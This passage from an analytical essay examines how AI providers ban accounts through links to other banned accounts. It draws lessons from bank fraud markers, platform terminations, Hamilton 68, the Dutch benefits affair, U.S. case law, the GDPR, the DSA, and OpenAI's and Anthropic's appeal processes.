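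The provider could hide the first decision from the second reviewer by mixing in accounts that it has not banned. A reviewer who expects every account to be guilty may read ambiguous prompts as signs of misuse. The provider could also use the mix to measure how often reviewers find accounts guilty that earlier checks had cleared.

Even blind reviewers make mistakes, and these matter most when wrongful bans are rare. If 1% of bans are wrong, and reviewers recognise 90% of those but also mistakenly clear 2% of real abusers, the audit would find an error rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true figure. A provider could correct for this if it knew how often its reviewers made each kind of mistake.

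OpenAI has an unusual opportunity to estimate how often its appeals process upholds a wrongful ban, a figure missing from Anthropic's totals. It knows that it wrongly suspended a set of accounts on 5 June, and some of those users may have appealed before it discovered the fault. The share of those appeals that it rejected would be a direct estimate.

Outside auditors would need access to the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and social media platforms, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of account suspension cases, platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content it needs for an independent review. AI accounts hold more private material than most social media accounts, so an auditor might have to work inside the company or review only the cases of users who consent. Relying on consent would make the sample less representative,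 since abusers have little reason to give it.

Providers could publish separate counts for bans based on an account's own conduct, its location, payment fraud and links to other accounts. For each reason, they could also give the number of appeals and reversals and the error rate from the audit. Organisation-level bans need a count of the people affected, because a single decision can remove 70 users. Accounts restored in bulk after a fault need to be counted separately. Publishing these figures would not tell abusers how many shared cards or addresses trigger a ban.

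## What have banks, marketplaces and social platforms learned from linking accounts?

Banks, marketplaces and social networks were penalizing people for links to other accounts long before AI providers had many customers. Outsiders also know more about some of these companies' mistakes than about those of AI providers, because an ombudsman, a regulator, another company or the press obtained the evidence.

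### Fraud markers at British banks

British banks warn each other about customers through Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation that runs the National Fraud Database. A member that believes a customer has committed fraud can file an entry called a marker, which other members can find when they search for that person. Like a signal in Lantern, a marker shares one company's suspicion with many others. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* requires members to contribute their own cases to benefit from everyone else's.

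Before a member files, it needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or attempted a fraud or financial crime, and its evidence must be clear, relevant and rigorous. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, publishes decisions on how banks apply this standard of proof. *DRN 6276164*, about a TSB customer, explains that the bank did not have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt but needed more than "mere suspicion or concern". A bank does not need a criminal conviction either, according to *DRN 3619227*.

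The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 3570640* describes a more concrete test, under which a bank essentially needed enough information to make a formal report to the police. Cifas has since changed its wording, and the Service's *DRN 5681712* notes that this part of the standard no longer mentions the police. The old test was useful because it made a bank consider whether it would repeat the accusation to someone who might investigate it.

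The decision that mentions the police also shows how a link can lead to a marker. Tesco Personal Finance had filed one against a Mr P because his account had received fraudulent funds. Such a payment is strong evidence that a fraudster used the account, but weaker evidence that its holder knew, since people lend accounts to friends and sell cars to strangers. The ombudsman therefore had to judge Mr P's explanation, found it unreliable without supporting evidence, and held him responsible for the activity on the account. An honest customer without messages or receipts might also have lost, but at least someone outside the bank considered Mr P's explanation.

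A law firm's guide on the legal website Mondaq lists what ombudsmen have considered in these disputes, including whether the bank investigated first and gave the customer a chance to explain.

A marker filed by one bank usually makes it hard for the customer to get new financial products elsewhere, for a period that depends on the customer's age. A Halifax customer complained that other lenders had refused her credit, and in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6164429* a marker had affected the financing of a man's education. Removing a marker does not necessarily make up for such losses. In the service's *DRN 4886238*, an investigator found too little evidence that a Mr M had committed a financial crime and told the lender Zopa to remove its marker, but rejected his claim for compensation. Both sides asked for a review, and the ombudsman reached the same outcome.

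To challenge a marker, a person can ask Cifas for the data it holds on them, then complain to the member that filed it, and then ask Cifas to review the complaint. If that fails, they can go to the ombudsman or to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. The published decisions cover only people who persisted that far, so we can't tell from them what share of all markers are wrong. But they do include a case that a bank lost because its evidence was too weak. Customers of AI providers can't yet look up any such decision.

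### "Associated" accounts at Google and Amazon

Google can close a developer's account on Google Play, its app store, because of someone else's conduct. Its notices refer to earlier violations "by this or associated, previously-terminated Google Play Developer accounts". A developer who gets this notice can't tell whether Google is accusing them of breaking a rule or has linked their account to one that did.

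In either case, Google removes all the developer's apps from the store, and the developer loses their users, statistics and ratings and can't publish new apps.

*Google terminated a company's Play Store account* reports that the games company Raya Games lost its account over the violations of a former employee, three years after that person had left. Google suspended the personal account of the company's Nadalizadeh on 4 February and terminated a second company account on 10 March. Google appears to have linked the accounts through access and permissions. It took 46 days to answer the first appeal, and by the time it replied on 13 March, with a rejection in what looked like standard wording, it had already acted against both of the other accounts.

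Giving an employee access to an account creates a real link, so Google's data may have been accurate. But what the person did after leaving is very little evidence about the company. The case supports letting links expire. It also suggests that while an account's appeal is pending, a provider should not extend suspicion to linked accounts without separate evidence against them.

Other developers say they could not work out which account had led Google to terminate theirs. In *account is terminated for unknow reason*, a post on Google's help forum, a developer describes losing an account while trying to publish a puzzle game for testing. Having freelanced for six years, the developer checked every client's account and found none that Google had terminated. Every appeal got the same email in reply. In the petition *Google Terminated Our Start-up By Terminating Our Google Play Publisher Account*,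 a start-up quotes the same notice and says that none of its games had been suspended since the first came out in 2018.

Both complaints are one-sided, and a developer with something to hide could have written either. Google may have had a good reason not to name the other account, because naming it could reveal a stranger's ban or help abusers separate their accounts better. But without the name, an honest freelancer has to guess which of many clients, colleagues or borrowed computers to explain.

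Amazon also suspends sellers whose accounts it considers related to one it has already closed. Until 2019, its terms let it close any seller's account at once without giving a reason. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, began proceedings in November 2018 after many sellers complained. The following July, Amazon agreed to change its terms worldwide, as the Bundeskartellamt (2019) announced. Amazon would have to give 30 days' notice of an ordinary termination. It could still block a seller or terminate an account immediately over an alleged legal infringement, but it would have to tell the seller and give reasons. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Updates Seller Agreement after Scrutiny from Germany* (2019) reproduces Amazon's summary, which adds a right to appeal "in certain circumstances".

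These were real improvements, but they were not specifically about related accounts, which the authority's figures don't count separately. Amazon permanently blocked more than 250,000 seller accounts in 2018 and temporarily blocked over 30,000, mainly for fraud, but also for counterfeiting and other intellectual property violations. Google's notices also show that a duty to give reasons may not be enough, because recipients can do very little with a reason like "associated account".

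The authority also got Amazon to significantly cut back a clause that required sellers to get the company's written approval before making public statements about their business with it. This change may have mattered just as much. Customers who can't talk about a wrongful suspension are less likely to find out that others had the same problem, and a regulator is less likely to hear of it.

### YouTube and the Japanese channel

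Publicity seems to have helped the owner of Enderman, a YouTube channel about Windows with more than 350,000 subscribers. In November 2025 YouTube removed his second channel, Andrew, because it was "linked to" a channel that YouTube had terminated for three copyright strikes. The terminated channel was Japanese, and the owner of Enderman denied any association with it, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). On 3 November he posted a video titled "My channel is getting terminated", and he soon lost the main channel too.

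The link between Andrew and Enderman was correct, since the same person ran both channels. But the link to the Japanese channel was apparently wrong, and the correct link extended that mistake to another channel. A reviewer who checked only whether Andrew and Enderman had the same owner would have upheld the termination of a channel that had nothing to do with the original offence.

YouTube later restored the main channel, and a couple of other creators with the same complaint also thanked it for returning theirs. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* says it isn't clear how YouTube decides that channels are connected. Creator Handbook reports that Enderman said nobody had reviewed the case before the ban.

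On 13 November YouTube replied publicly to the wider complaints. Its staff had spent a week reviewing hundreds of social media posts and the channels behind them. They upheld the vast majority of terminations, overturned "a handful", and found no bugs, according to PPC Land.

That reply is some evidence that many of the complaints were unfounded, but it does not give the error rate for linking. The staff started from people who had complained in public, and they counted terminations for all reasons together. They were also checking their own company's decisions. And even software without bugs can link accounts falsely. If YouTube closed every channel that was more than 95% likely to share an owner with a banned channel, and its estimates were accurate, some of the people it banned would still be innocent.

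Totals of terminated accounts don't help much. YouTube terminated more than 12 million channels in 2025, but its support team pointed out that these didn't belong to 12 million creators, because one scammer's account can hold hundreds of channels. Esports News UK's *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers' livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted* quotes the team's explanation that a financial scam in South-East Asia had caused much of the latest increase. The explanation is plausible, and it means scammers' channels would distort an error rate for YouTube just as resellers' throwaway accounts do for AI providers.

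### A real protest with a fake host

In the Facebook case, the link was useful and the investigators treated it with care, but the company's choice of what to remove still harmed people who had done nothing wrong.

On 31 July 2018 Facebook removed eight pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts for hiding who was behind them. Facebook had noticed one of the pages, Resisters, through its links to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation that had run fake accounts around the 2016 American election. One IRA account had shared one of the page's events, and another had been an administrator of the page for seven minutes. *#TrollTracker* (2018), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, suggests that an operator noticed the mistake and hurried to undo it.

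Facebook (2018) said it was following thousands of such leads and that some turned up nothing, because the IRA had engaged with many legitimate pages as well. This lead helped it find the other fake accounts, but it did not treat the seven minutes as proof that the IRA ran the page. Alex Stamos, its chief security officer, told reporters that Facebook considered the connection "interesting but not determinative" and warned that someone else could have copied the IRA's methods, which Facebook had helped to publicise. The company declined to name anyone as responsible.

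The trouble was that Facebook also disabled an event Resisters had created, "No Unite the Right 2 – DC", to protest a white supremacist rally in Washington that August. Facebook knew that the five other pages co-hosting it were legitimate. More than 600 people had said they would attend, and about 2,600 were interested.

HuffPost reports that a coalition of local groups had taken over planning the protest and spent hundreds of hours on it. Facebook had emailed the organisers at about nine the evening before, asking to talk about the event, but didn't mention fake accounts or a plan to delete anything. Several activists thought the email looked like spam or an attempt to steal their passwords. By the next night, news outlets were describing the protesters as pawns of a Russian operation. One organiser said they were answering callers who asked "So, are you Russia?" when they should have been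 preparing the protest.

Even some of the administrators of the Resisters page were real people. Brendan Orsinger, a Washington activist, had accepted an invitation to help run it because its roughly 20,000 followers would be useful to him. He came to suspect that "Mary", one of his contacts there, was fake, but said many of the others were real. Facebook confirmed that the pages had both authentic and inauthentic administrators. It had also cited the use of VPNs as a sign of concealment, though activists often use them to avoid harassment.

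Nathaniel Gleicher, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, said the company took the event down because leaving it up while sharing it with the public could draw attention to the people who had signed up. But hiding the guest list might also have protected them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed to an earlier solution (EFF, 2018). In 2010, Facebook removed an Egyptian protest page because its administrator used a false name, then allowed it back once another administrator stepped in. Facebook could have offered the five co-hosts the same arrangement in 2018.

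The lasting damage is hard to measure. In Colorlines' *Was It Racist for Facebook to Take Down a Page*, an organiser said the removal cut them off from people they had reached through the page. Facebook offered to help promote a replacement, and interest in the new page eventually came close to interest in the original, according to KPBS (2018). Thousands of counter-protesters turned up to oppose about two dozen white supremacists. KPBS judged that the clearest effect had been confusion among organisers and protesters, which may have been the aim of whoever ran the fake accounts.

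### Hamilton 68

Facebook treated whether an account was fake and whether it was Russian as separate questions. A public project at about the same time found it much harder to separate such claims.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a group hosted by the American think tank German Marshall Fund, launched the Hamilton 68 dashboard in August 2017. It showed which topics were popular among about 600 Twitter accounts "linked to Russian influence efforts online". Journalists cited it frequently, often as a measure of what Russian bots were promoting.

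The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* explains how its researchers built the list from three sets of seeds: users who openly supported Russia, users who spread disinformation in step with Russian state media, and accounts that appeared to be automated. From these they collected networks of thousands of accounts, then scored each account on measures such as how often it interacted with others inside its network compared with people outside. The accounts with the highest "in-groupness" were most similar to the seeds.

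The researchers estimated that the list was at least 98% accurate, so up to 12 accounts might not belong on it. They kept the names secret because they did not want to accuse even one person wrongly, and because the users would have changed their behaviour.

Twitter worked out the list anyway from the requests the dashboard sent to its servers. Its staff counted 644 accounts, of which 36 (5.6%) were registered in Russia. Racket News, in an article very hostile to the project, quotes internal emails in which staff wrote that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots" and that most belonged to legitimate people, largely in the United States, Canada and Britain. Yoel Roth, who led Twitter's trust and safety work, complained that the dashboard would take conservative conversations and "accuse them of being Russian". The list included a Chicago lawyer who had written a book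 about the American constitution.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied that it had never claimed every account was Russian or automated, and that it had said at the time that some users were real people and many were not in Russia. The original methodology supports this. It describes users who spread Russian themes knowingly or unknowingly, and says that some had no connection to the Russian government. The group also says it never shared the list in a way that would have let anyone use it to silence the people on it.

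The two sides were partly measuring different things. A sincere American active in a network that promotes Russian themes is a correct result if the list is meant to identify users active in that network, but an error if it is meant to identify accounts Russia controls. The list could conceivably be 98% accurate by the first standard, and most of it may have been wrong by the second. Twitter's 36 registrations don't settle whether Russia controlled the accounts, since a Russian operator can register from anywhere, but its staff also found that most of the users looked genuine.

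The defence is weaker on how carefully anyone had checked the accounts. The methodology mentions a manual review of the final list, but the team later replied that it did not individually review or verify every account. Both can be true if the manual review only looked for obvious mistakes, but such a review could hardly support a figure as precise as 98%. The group did correct journalists who misused its data, but the phrase "linked to Russian influence" was easy to misunderstand.

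Keeping the list secret protected the people on it from being named, but it also prevented them from objecting. Twitter could have told them, and Roth suggested an ultimatum that if the Alliance didn't release the list, Twitter would. Colleagues advised caution, and the people listed found out only years later. The Alliance retired the dashboard in December 2018. Its replacement followed only official and state-backed accounts, which it could name openly.

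### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority also judged people by the network they belonged to, with far worse results. Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare, and many arrange the care through an agency. In 2014 the authority suspected fraud at an agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of parents who used it, before establishing what each family had done.

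The agency was the equivalent of a hub among AI accounts, and one family's false claim would not have been evidence against another. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families. Parents had to send in documents to prove their innocence, often without learning what was missing from their files.

Strict rules greatly increased the amount a family under suspicion could owe. If a parent had not paid a small part of the childcare bill, or could not document the payment, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Many ordinary claims contain some error in the paperwork, so checking suspected families closely also turned up mistakes that seemed to confirm the suspicion.

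Journalists, two members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the parents pursued the affair for years. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called it an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. By then the authority had also treated thousands of other parents unfairly, in cases well beyond this one agency.

### Which lessons carry over to AI services?

The most useful lesson for AI providers is to decide what a link proves separately from whom a response will affect. Facebook was right to follow up a seven-minute connection without treating it as proof, but removing the event affected five hosts it knew to be genuine. An AI provider faces the same choice when it finds one abuser in a company of 70 people, because it may be certain about the abuser but have no evidence against the other 69.

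AI providers can often find such evidence more easily than Facebook could, because a social network mostly sees what people publish, while an AI provider also sees the drafts and the instructions behind them. For example, the Kenyan marketer's instructions to Claude revealed a deception that would have been hard to prove from the tweets alone. If Orsinger and "Mary" had both used an AI service, their prompts might have shown which of them was inventing a person.

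However, people write things they never intend to publish, so a draft is weaker evidence of an act than a post. A novelist may ask for propaganda in a character's voice, and an employee may test a prompt that their company later rejects. Reading a linked person's conversations to clear them of suspicion is also much more intrusive than reading their public posts, especially if they have discussed their health or marriage.

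Privacy also makes the provider's mistakes harder for others to find. Enderman's viewers could look at both channels and see how little the two had in common. Researchers could study the pages that Facebook had removed, and Twitter could reconstruct the Hamilton 68 list because the accounts were on its own service. Nobody outside an AI company can compare two customers' prompts, and the customers usually see only their own. A person wrongly linked to a stranger may have only an email to show a journalist.

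Outside institutions could make up for this, but AI providers have few comparable to the Financial Ombudsman. The Bundeskartellamt's intervention may also be hard to repeat, because the agency relied on its powers against companies that dominate a market. A customer banned by one AI provider can usually buy access from another, which weakens the case for similar proceedings. Having other providers to turn to would help banned customers much less if providers shared their names, as banks share markers. Before building such a database, providers would need something like Cifas' standard of proof and a reviewer who can see the evidence.

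AI providers can reply that they fear worse harms than a fraudulent loan or a fake protest page, and so have to act on weaker evidence. There is some truth in this. Let *p* be the probability that an account is abusive, *H* the harm that a ban would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that the ban would do if it isn't. The expected benefit exceeds the expected cost when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

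If acting against an innocent account would do as much harm as acting against a guilty one would prevent, the provider should be more than 50% sure of guilt before it acts. If the harm prevented would be 99 times the harm done, 1% is enough. The ratio could be much higher still for an account that may belong to someone building a biological weapon, and it could be below one for a spammer.

But *H* includes only harm that the ban would prevent. The operator of the life scientists' platform soon returned after being banned, so closing those accounts prevented less harm than the danger of the research might suggest. The most serious abuse is also the rarest. If one account in a million belongs to a weapon-maker, and a link multiplies those odds by 1,000, the chance that the linked account is dangerous is only about 0.1%. A ban based on the link alone would be justified only if banning a dangerous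 account prevented about 1,000 times as much harm as banning an innocent customer caused.

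## What process is owed to someone accused through a link?

A provider that has decided how sure it must be before a ban still has to decide what it owes the person it is about to ban. The case against banning people on links alone rests on three premises:

1. A sanction is fair only if the person who bears it was at fault.
2. A link to someone else's account is not a fault.
3. A ban is a sanction.

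If all three premises are true, a provider acts unfairly when it bans someone only because of a link. There is a serious objection to each premise, and another objection to telling the person why they were banned.

### Does a provider need to show fault?

A private company can respond to the first premise by saying that it may choose its customers. A tailor may turn down a commission without accusing anyone, so an AI provider could likewise close an account it considers too risky.

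A provider's freedom to choose its customers explains why many innocent customers would have no legal claim. But unlike a tailor who turns someone away before taking any money, a provider that has sold a subscription and published its grounds for ending it has made a promise. Telling a customer that they broke the rules also goes beyond choosing customers, because it is an accusation and may be false.

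The law sometimes makes people pay for wrongs they did not commit. If a delivery driver causes a crash at work, the employer usually has to pay, but the employer chose the driver, directs the work and profits from it. Two customers of the same mobile carrier have no such relationship.

### A link as evidence of fault

The second premise is true, but a link can still be good evidence that the same person controls both accounts. Courts convict people on circumstantial evidence, and a provider can't wait for certainty either.

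Suppose one card pays for ten accounts, and the provider knows from past cases that nine in ten such accounts belong to the abuser. If it bans all ten on that figure alone, it should expect to ban one innocent person, and the only reason it can give her is that most people in her position are guilty. She might be able to show that she borrowed the card from her brother and has used the account for two years to plan lessons, but the provider will learn this only if it asks. A strong link therefore justifies demanding an explanation, and sometimes a ban if none comes, but the provider must consider any explanation it receives.

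### Prevention and punishment

The most difficult objection is to the third premise. A health authority can quarantine a traveller who did nothing wrong, because quarantine is meant to stop an infection rather than punish anyone. A provider can make the same argument for restricting an account that might belong to someone building a weapon.

Prevention doesn't require fault, but it has other conditions. A quarantine ends when the danger does, and the authority doesn't tell the traveller's employer that he misbehaved. A permanent ban for "violating our policies" continues after any danger has passed, and it accuses the user of misconduct. If a provider defends a ban as prevention, it should call it a precaution, set a date to review it and keep it out of any record of proven abuse. Even a purely preventive measure leaves room for the person to show that they are harmless, as the traveller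 can by asking for a test.

### Reasons that abusers can also read

A person has to know what they are suspected of to answer it. But a provider that explains its reasons to innocent customers also explains them to abusers. Someone with 30 accounts who receives 30 detailed notices could work out which signals linked the accounts and avoid them next time.

The risk of helping abusers evade detection is a good reason to withhold thresholds, weights and the exact feature, but a weaker reason to withhold the *kind* of link. An abuser would learn little from the notice "This account shares a payment method with an account we closed for fraud", since they already know which cards they used, while a woman who borrowed her brother's card would learn what she needs to explain. The notice can leave out the other account's identity to avoid revealing someone else's ban.

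Some abusers would still learn something, especially by comparing many notices. In the few cases where disclosing even the kind of link would endanger an investigation, a provider could withhold it, as long as a reviewer who had no part in the decision sees the full evidence instead.

### Personal guilt in two Supreme Court cases

American courts have had to decide how closely someone must be tied to a group to be held responsible for what it did. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Scales v. United States* (1961), Scales faced six years in prison for belonging to the Communist Party, under a law against membership in groups that advocate the violent overthrow of the government. He argued that the law made him guilty merely by association.

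The Court accepted the principle that "guilt is personal" but upheld his conviction. It read the law as covering only active members who knew about the party's illegal advocacy and specifically intended to overthrow the government by violence. A member who saw the party as a way to pursue legitimate aims might be "foolish, deluded, or perhaps merely optimistic", but was not a criminal.

The Court also found that teaching from Marxist classics, distributing party literature and meeting in secret were not enough by themselves to prove that the party advocated violence, though they could support other evidence. An investigator could treat shared political doctrine or the use of a VPN in the same way.

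Scales had at least chosen to join the party, whereas people who share a carrier's IP address have no say in who else uses it. But he faced prison, which is far worse than losing an AI account, so a civil case is a closer comparison.

That case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982). Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, had boycotted white merchants to demand equal rights. Some participants used violence or threats, and the Mississippi courts held nearly all the defendants liable for everything the merchants had lost over seven years.

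The Supreme Court rejected this. It ruled that association alone could make someone liable only if the group itself had unlawful goals and the person specifically intended to further them. Attending weekly meetings of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was not enough. Nor was belonging to the "Black Hats", a group that watched the stores, even though some of its members had been violent. The merchants could recover from the violent individuals, but only for losses the violence caused. A provider makes the same mistake as the Mississippi courts if it counts everything in a cluster as part of one abuser's operation.

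The Court added that people have no legal duty to disown others' acts if they are not otherwise liable for them. Likewise, a provider should not infer that someone is guilty because they never reported a colleague's abuse of the service.

The ruling also cites *Healy v. James*, in which a state college refused to recognise a student group because of its ties to a disruptive national organisation. The Court held that the affiliation alone didn't justify the refusal. The idea of personal responsibility therefore applies to losing a privilege as well as to prison and damages.

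The principle against guilt by association doesn't protect people who work together on a crime. An encyclopedia article, *Guilt by Association*, notes that members of a conspiracy may be guilty of what their fellow conspirators did. A provider that can show two people planned an influence operation together may hold both responsible, no matter which of them wrote the posts.

### Why the Constitution does not bind a provider

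These rulings interpret the First and Fifth Amendments, which limit what the government can do. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a private company does not become subject to the First Amendment just by running a forum where others speak. The merchants in Mississippi were private too, but the Constitution applied because they needed a state court to make the protesters pay damages, whereas a provider can close an account without going to court.

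There are exceptions, such as when the government compels a company to act or acts jointly with it. If officials ordered a ban, it could raise constitutional questions, but a company's own decision to send indicators to the authorities probably would not.

Scales and the boycotters therefore give a provider good moral guidance, but a banned customer who wants something enforceable has to look to data protection law, regulation or the contract.

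### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The most promising right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It protects people from decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards.

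Many bans will fall outside Article 22. Losing a free account used for recipes is probably not significant enough to qualify, while a freelance programmer who loses their main tool has a better argument. The article protects only individuals, so a company like Belo couldn't invoke it on its own behalf.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when the German credit agency SCHUFA calculated a credit score, that was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score in deciding whether to offer a contract. The court was considering a defence similar to one an AI provider might make, that its software only calculates a score and a person makes the decision. The same reasoning could apply to a linking score that staff almost always follow. It fits best if the score comes from an outside vendor, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies.

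The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a closer case in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers after software flagged signs of fraud, and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found this review little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown how qualified the staff were, and the drivers had no chance to speak to them before being deactivated. A provider that has someone approve hundreds of bans an hour might face the same criticism. The ruling is less help to a casual user, though, because the drivers had lost a source of income.

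In another Court of Justice ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the check had actually used her data. The explanation had to be one she could understand, so a complex formula was not enough. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

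Review by a regulator suits account linking well because the evidence nearly always involves another person's data, and the provider nearly always has a detection method to protect. The regulator could check both without showing either to an abuser.

### Which AI services does the Digital Services Act cover?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, gives users more specific rights, but these depend on the kind of service.

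| Kind of service | What it owes a banned user |
|---|---|
| Hosting service, which stores what users provide | Clear and specific reasons, including the facts it relied on and any use of automation |
| Online platform, which also spreads that material to the public | The above, plus a free complaints system with qualified staff, and access to an outside dispute body |
| Very large search engine | No individual hearing by virtue of its size, but a duty to assess and reduce risks to society |

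The duty to give reasons applies when a company acts because material the user provided is illegal or breaks the company's terms. That covers a ban for writing propaganda in a public post, but it is less clear whether it covers a ban for sharing a payment card with a propagandist. The smallest companies are exempt from most platform duties, and the outside body's decisions are not binding.

It is also hard to say which kind of service a chatbot is. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of custom versions called GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. It says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through internal complaints. It does not list the API, so a developer who loses API access may not have these rights. Anthropic says only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the law.

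On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold for this designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of about 185.6 million for ChatGPT search in the six months to September 2026. Anthropic reported being well below the threshold in the six months to October 2025.

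Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reports that the designation may leave most of the chatbot's conversations uncovered. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Even if they are right, the extra duties start only in January 2027 and mainly concern risks to society. Outside researchers will be able to request data about those risks, which might eventually reveal patterns of wrongful bans but won't give anyone a hearing.

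On social media, even a clear right to outside review depends on the company's cooperation. Appeals Centre Europe had decided only 29 of more than 340 eligible disputes about YouTube because YouTube had sent it no content, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

### What the contracts promise

A customer's contract can matter more than any of these laws, and its terms depend on where the customer lives. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside Europe, let the company close an account "if we determine" that the user broke its rules or that their use could cause harm. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* give similar grounds but require the company to decide "reasonably and objectively". In them, OpenAI also promises to make reasonable efforts to warn users before closing their accounts so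 that they can export their data, unless a warning would be inappropriate, risky or illegal.

In both versions, the grounds concern what the user did or how their own use might cause harm, so a ban based only on a stranger's conduct fits neither. The user is also responsible for everything that happens under their own account, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* include the same rule. That rule could count against someone whose password was stolen, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for a different account.

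Europeans can take a dispute to their local courts. Most other customers have to use private arbitration unless they opted out within 30 days of opening the account. They can still bring individual claims in a small claims court, but they can't join a class action, which would be the natural way to challenge a faulty linking rule. OpenAI also limits its liability to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. Someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if the ban lost them a client.

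California law governs these terms. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992), the state's Supreme Court said that a party with discretionary power over another must use it in good faith, but held that this duty doesn't forbid what the contract expressly allows. A customer might therefore win by showing that OpenAI never really determined anything, but would probably lose if they showed only that OpenAI was mistaken.

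Federal consumer law, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, could apply to a provider that promised a human review and didn't carry one out. Customers can't sue under that law themselves, so enforcement depends on whether the Federal Trade Commission decides to act.

### How appeals work now

Anthropic asks banned users to log in and fill out an appeal form, which goes to its Safeguards team. It sets no deadline and warns that replies are taking longer than usual. Users on its Free, Pro and Max plans can export their data after a ban, but the company may restrict this depending on the violation.

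Anthropic has a separate route for people whose own account is in good standing but whose organisation is on hold because of "unusual activity". They see which organisation is affected and can click "Request a review". This separates the member from the group, unlike the email to the agricultural technology company's staff. Anthropic is less careful about this distinction with API customers. Their warnings depend on violations across their entire account, so one app user who breaks the rules could contribute to a warning for the whole business.

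OpenAI asks people to appeal through the link in their ban email, or through a form if they can't find the email. They can report unauthorised charges and say when they think someone broke into the account, which helps victims of theft. OpenAI doesn't ask in its instructions who else uses the person's card, device or network.

Neither company lists a link to a banned account among its reasons for a ban. Someone either company bans over such a link may therefore hear only that they broke the rules, and could waste the appeal defending prompts that nobody objected to.

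OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a chance to change one's behaviour before a possible ban. That works for someone who wrote a forbidden prompt, but a person flagged only because they share a carrier's IP address with an abuser has no behaviour to change.

OpenAI's promises about appeals are also cautious. According to its *Transparency & content moderation*, the company "may" give details and reasons, and "may" reassess its decision. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* is more definite, with a target of 10 business days for reports, appeals and complaints, and more time for complex reports. After the suspensions in June, staff invited rvarella to appeal again but could not say how long it would take. The user had years of work in the account and asked to at least get the data back.

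### A rule of association that anyone can read

Anthropic also openly excludes some customers because of their associations. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies that are controlled through their ownership from places where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, such as China, no matter where the companies operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) quotes an outside comment that no major American AI company had previously imposed a "formal, public prohibition of this kind".

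The rule doesn't require fault. Anthropic argues that governments can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees want. A software firm in Lyon with a Chinese parent can lose access to Claude even if its employees use it only to fix invoices.

Yet the rule is fairer to that firm than a secret inference would be. The firm can find out in advance that it is excluded, make other plans and correct a mistake by producing its share register. Anthropic can exclude it without accusing its staff of spying. Critics can also see Anthropic's rule and argue that the 50% threshold is too strict, too lenient or irrelevant.

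The rule is less precise than it looks, because majority ownership is only one example of control. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of the firm in Lyon. The Chinese company's share of the firm is 36% (0.6 × 0.6), but it could control the firm through a majority at each step. Anthropic didn't specify in its announcement how to count indirect ownership, although its stated concern about control suggests that the firm is excluded.

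Anthropic still has to find out who owns its customers. If it guessed from an employee's name or a network address, it would again be relying on secret inference, and the published rule would protect nobody. A firm needs to know both the rule and the evidence Anthropic used to apply it.

A provider could publish similar rules for other links, such as a limit of five accounts per payment card. Abusers would then use a new card for every five accounts, so publishing the rules works better for limits that are hard to evade than for subtle signals.

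### A minimum standard and its cost

A provider that bans someone because of a link should at least notify them, tell them what kind of link it relied on, and give them a human reviewer, a deadline and access to their data. The two companies' published policies provide only some of these protections.

| Safeguard | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Shows banned users their status when they log in | "May" notify; promises Europeans reasonable efforts before termination, with exceptions |
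| Kind of link | No commitment | No commitment |
| Human reviewer | Safeguards team can investigate | A team reviews appeals |
| Deadline | None | 10-business-day target on its UK page |
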